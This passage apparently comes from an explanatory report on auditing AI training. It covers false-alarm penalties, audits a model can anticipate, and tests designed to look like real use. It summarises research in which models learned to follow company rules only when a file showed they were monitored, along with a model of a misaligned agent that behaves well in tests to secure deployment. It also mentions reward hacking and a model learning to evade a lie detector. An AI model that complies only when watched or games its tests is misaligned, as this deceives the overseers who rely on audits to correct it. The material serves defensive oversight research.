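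Suppose reviewers wrongly condemn 1% of the honest outputs they examine. With a penalty of 50, each audited honest output loses 0.5 on average, so at an audit rate of 2% the average loss across all honest outputs is only 0.01. However, false alarms make up a growing share of the penalties as training reduces the number of hacks. In a batch with 500 hacks, the audits catch about ten hacks and wrongly penalise about two honest outputs. Once there are only ten hacks per batch, the audits still penalise two honest outputs per batch but catch a hack only once in five batches, so ten of every eleven penalties discourage good work.

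Besides weakening deterrence, false alarms can teach a model not to attempt tasks. Suppose the model can decline a task and receive 0 without risking a penalty. The average reward for an honest attempt is its chance of success minus the average loss from false alarms. If that loss is 0.01, declining is better only when the chance of success is below 1%.

Deterring subtle hacks requires a penalty of 500, which raises the average loss on an honest attempt to 0.1. The model then does better by declining any task where its chance of success is below 10%. False alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If reviewers wrongly flag 20% of sound but unusual solutions, each such solution loses 2 on average, which is more than the reward for success. Training would then discourage unusual solutions even when they were certain to work.

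*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* proves a related result about people who apply for, say, a loan and can fake their qualifications. The chance of a false alarm rises in proportion to the audit rate. The share of correct decisions is highest at the lowest audit rate that deters faking, provided that auditing is better than not auditing. Auditing more than that only harms honest applicants, and at some point qualified people stop applying. The paper calls this the "over-penalization trap".

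Suppose half of the applicants are qualified, acceptance is worth 1, and faking lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.2. An applicant who is caught or wrongly flagged ends up 4 worse off than one who is accepted. Audits wrongly flag honest applicants 30% as often as they catch fakers. Faking stops being worthwhile at an audit rate of (1 − 0.2)/4 = 20%, and honest applicants stop applying above 1/(0.3 × 4), or about 83%.

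| Audit rate | What applicants do | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The unqualified fake | 50% |
| Just below 20% | The unqualified fake | 57% |
| 20% | Only the qualified apply | 97% |
| 80% | Only the qualified apply | 88% |
| Above 83% | Nobody applies | 50% |

The paper also compares ways to reach the same expected penalty. A firm that ignores the harm to people it wrongly accuses prefers the fewest audits and the heaviest penalty allowed. A planner who counts that harm, and believes it grows faster than the penalty, prefers more audits and a smaller penalty. In a version with a specific formula for the harm, the planner's best penalty doesn't depend on how much people gain by faking, so when that gain rises, the planner should audit more and keep the penalty the same.

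A developer training a model has reason to side with the planner, because false alarms damage its own product. They add a variance of about *peF*² to the rewards of honest outputs, where *p* is the audit rate, *e* is the false-alarm rate and *F* is the penalty. If *e* is 1%, this variance is 0.5 with an audit rate of 2% and a penalty of 50, but 0.05 with an audit rate of 20% and a penalty of 5. The average loss is the same in both cases.

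Cundy and Gleave found some evidence that false alarms can also help a model evade detection. In a variant of their method, they penalised every flagged answer without sending it to the expensive labeller. With 60,000 lies, a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this would save 48,600 expert reviews. At detection rates from 50% to 90%, the results resembled those of the original method. Above 90%, where false alarms became more common, lying began to rise again. Cundy and Gleave suggest that penalised honest answers gave the reward model extra information about what triggers the detector. They describe these results as preliminary, and much of the increase may come from a single trained model.

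### Audits that a model can see coming

A random draw made after the output is finished can't affect how the model writes it. If the developer makes the draw beforehand and something in the prompt reveals the result, the model can behave differently when an audit is coming.

Suppose 2% of prompts carry a visible mark and the developer audits exactly those, with perfect reviews and a penalty of 50. A hack earns −49 on a marked prompt and 1 on any other. The average is zero, as it would be if the developer audited a random, unmarked 2%. But the mark is part of the model's input, so training can make hacks rare on marked prompts and common on the other 98%. A longer time limit for audited tasks could serve as a mark. So could the type of task, if the developer audits all database tasks and no others.

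Even when the developer hides which outputs it will review, the model may still be able to tell training apart from real use. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, studied training in which every session is visibly monitored. They first trained the open model Kimi K2.6 to have several traits they thought ordinary training might produce. The model aimed to help as many people as possible over time, treated rules as means to that end, and knew how oversight works. None of this earlier training showed the model behaving differently when unobserved.

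The researchers then rewarded the model for following company rules that made it less helpful. In each session it could check a file to see whether anyone was monitoring it, and the company's policy included a warning that a breach found in review could end its deployment. The researchers ran the training four times on each of three tasks, for up to 20 steps per run, and compared how often the model followed the rules with and without monitoring.

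| Rule | Gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance before training | Average gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the expensive plan to every customer | 10 points | 95 points |
| Skip the code checks for users who don't pay | 1 point | 61 points |
| Send questions on sensitive topics to a weaker model, or withhold the answer | 18 points | 43 points |

Every training session was monitored, so a model that complied only when monitored would have earned the same reward as one that always complied. After training, between 92% and 100% of the written reasoning in monitored sessions treated oversight as a reason to comply, up from between 2% and 26%. The gap also appeared on tasks the model hadn't trained on and when the researchers presented the information about monitoring in other formats.

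The traits seem to matter more than the reward. A control model without them showed no gap after training on two of the tasks. On the sales task, its gap averaged 22 points, down from 35 before training. The remaining gap arose mostly because compliance had only partly spread to unmonitored sessions. However, the control had received far less earlier training, so either the content of the traits or the amount of training used to instil them could explain the difference between the models.

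Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose the traits and the wording of users' requests to encourage this behaviour, so the experiment shows that it can happen but gives little idea of how often it would in ordinary training. On the sales task, the smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B developed a gap of at least 96 points between monitored and unmonitored compliance in three of four runs. A larger Qwen model's gap didn't grow, and models from the Nemotron family never developed a large one. On the task with sensitive questions, continued training largely removed Kimi K2.6's gap in three of four runs, because the model began to comply without monitoring too. A developer who measured only monitored compliance wouldn't know whether the gap had shrunk.

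The developer can score some sessions that show no sign of monitoring, so that a model that complies only when it detects monitoring receives less reward than one that always complies. This works only if the model cannot distinguish these sessions from ones that nobody will ever score.

### Tests that look like real use

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, work out what such tests could achieve against an agent that plans ahead. In their model, a principal must decide whether to deploy an AI agent that may be misaligned, and can't punish it or limit its options. Tests are worthless if the agent can recognise them, because a misaligned agent will behave well until it is deployed. But the principal can run copies of the agent, or reset its memory, so that it can't tell a test from the real task or remember earlier tests.

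A misaligned agent then faces a dilemma. Bad behaviour in a test will reveal it, but good behaviour in the real task will waste its opportunity. Suppose it gains *R* from behaving badly once deployed, loses 1 from behaving well, and gets 0 if the principal never deploys it. It can't tell the situations apart, so it behaves well with the same probability *x* in all of them. If the principal deploys only agents that pass all *N* tests, the agent's average payoff is

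*x*^*N*((1 − *x*)*R* − *x*),

which is highest at *x* = *NR*/((*N* + 1)(*R* + 1)). For *R* = 3, this gives:

| Tests | Chance of good behaviour each time | Chance of passing every test | Chance of deployment followed by bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 9.5% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The tests both screen out misaligned agents and improve the behaviour of those that get through. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough tests, the principal can screen as accurately as it likes, even if it can't commit to a policy in advance. If it can commit, this holds even when the agent sees imperfect clues about whether a task is real.

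The principal can also leave the agent's memory intact and randomise the number of tests, so that the agent cannot be sure whether it is still being tested. This works only if the principal can commit to the scheme, because it must sometimes deploy an agent with less evidence than it would like. A principal free to reconsider would refuse to deploy the agent in those cases, and the tests would then be worthless.

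In this theory, an aligned agent always passes. But if each test had a 1% false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, ten tests would reject nearly 10% of aligned agents. So a developer who adds tests to catch misaligned models also needs a way to recheck failures.
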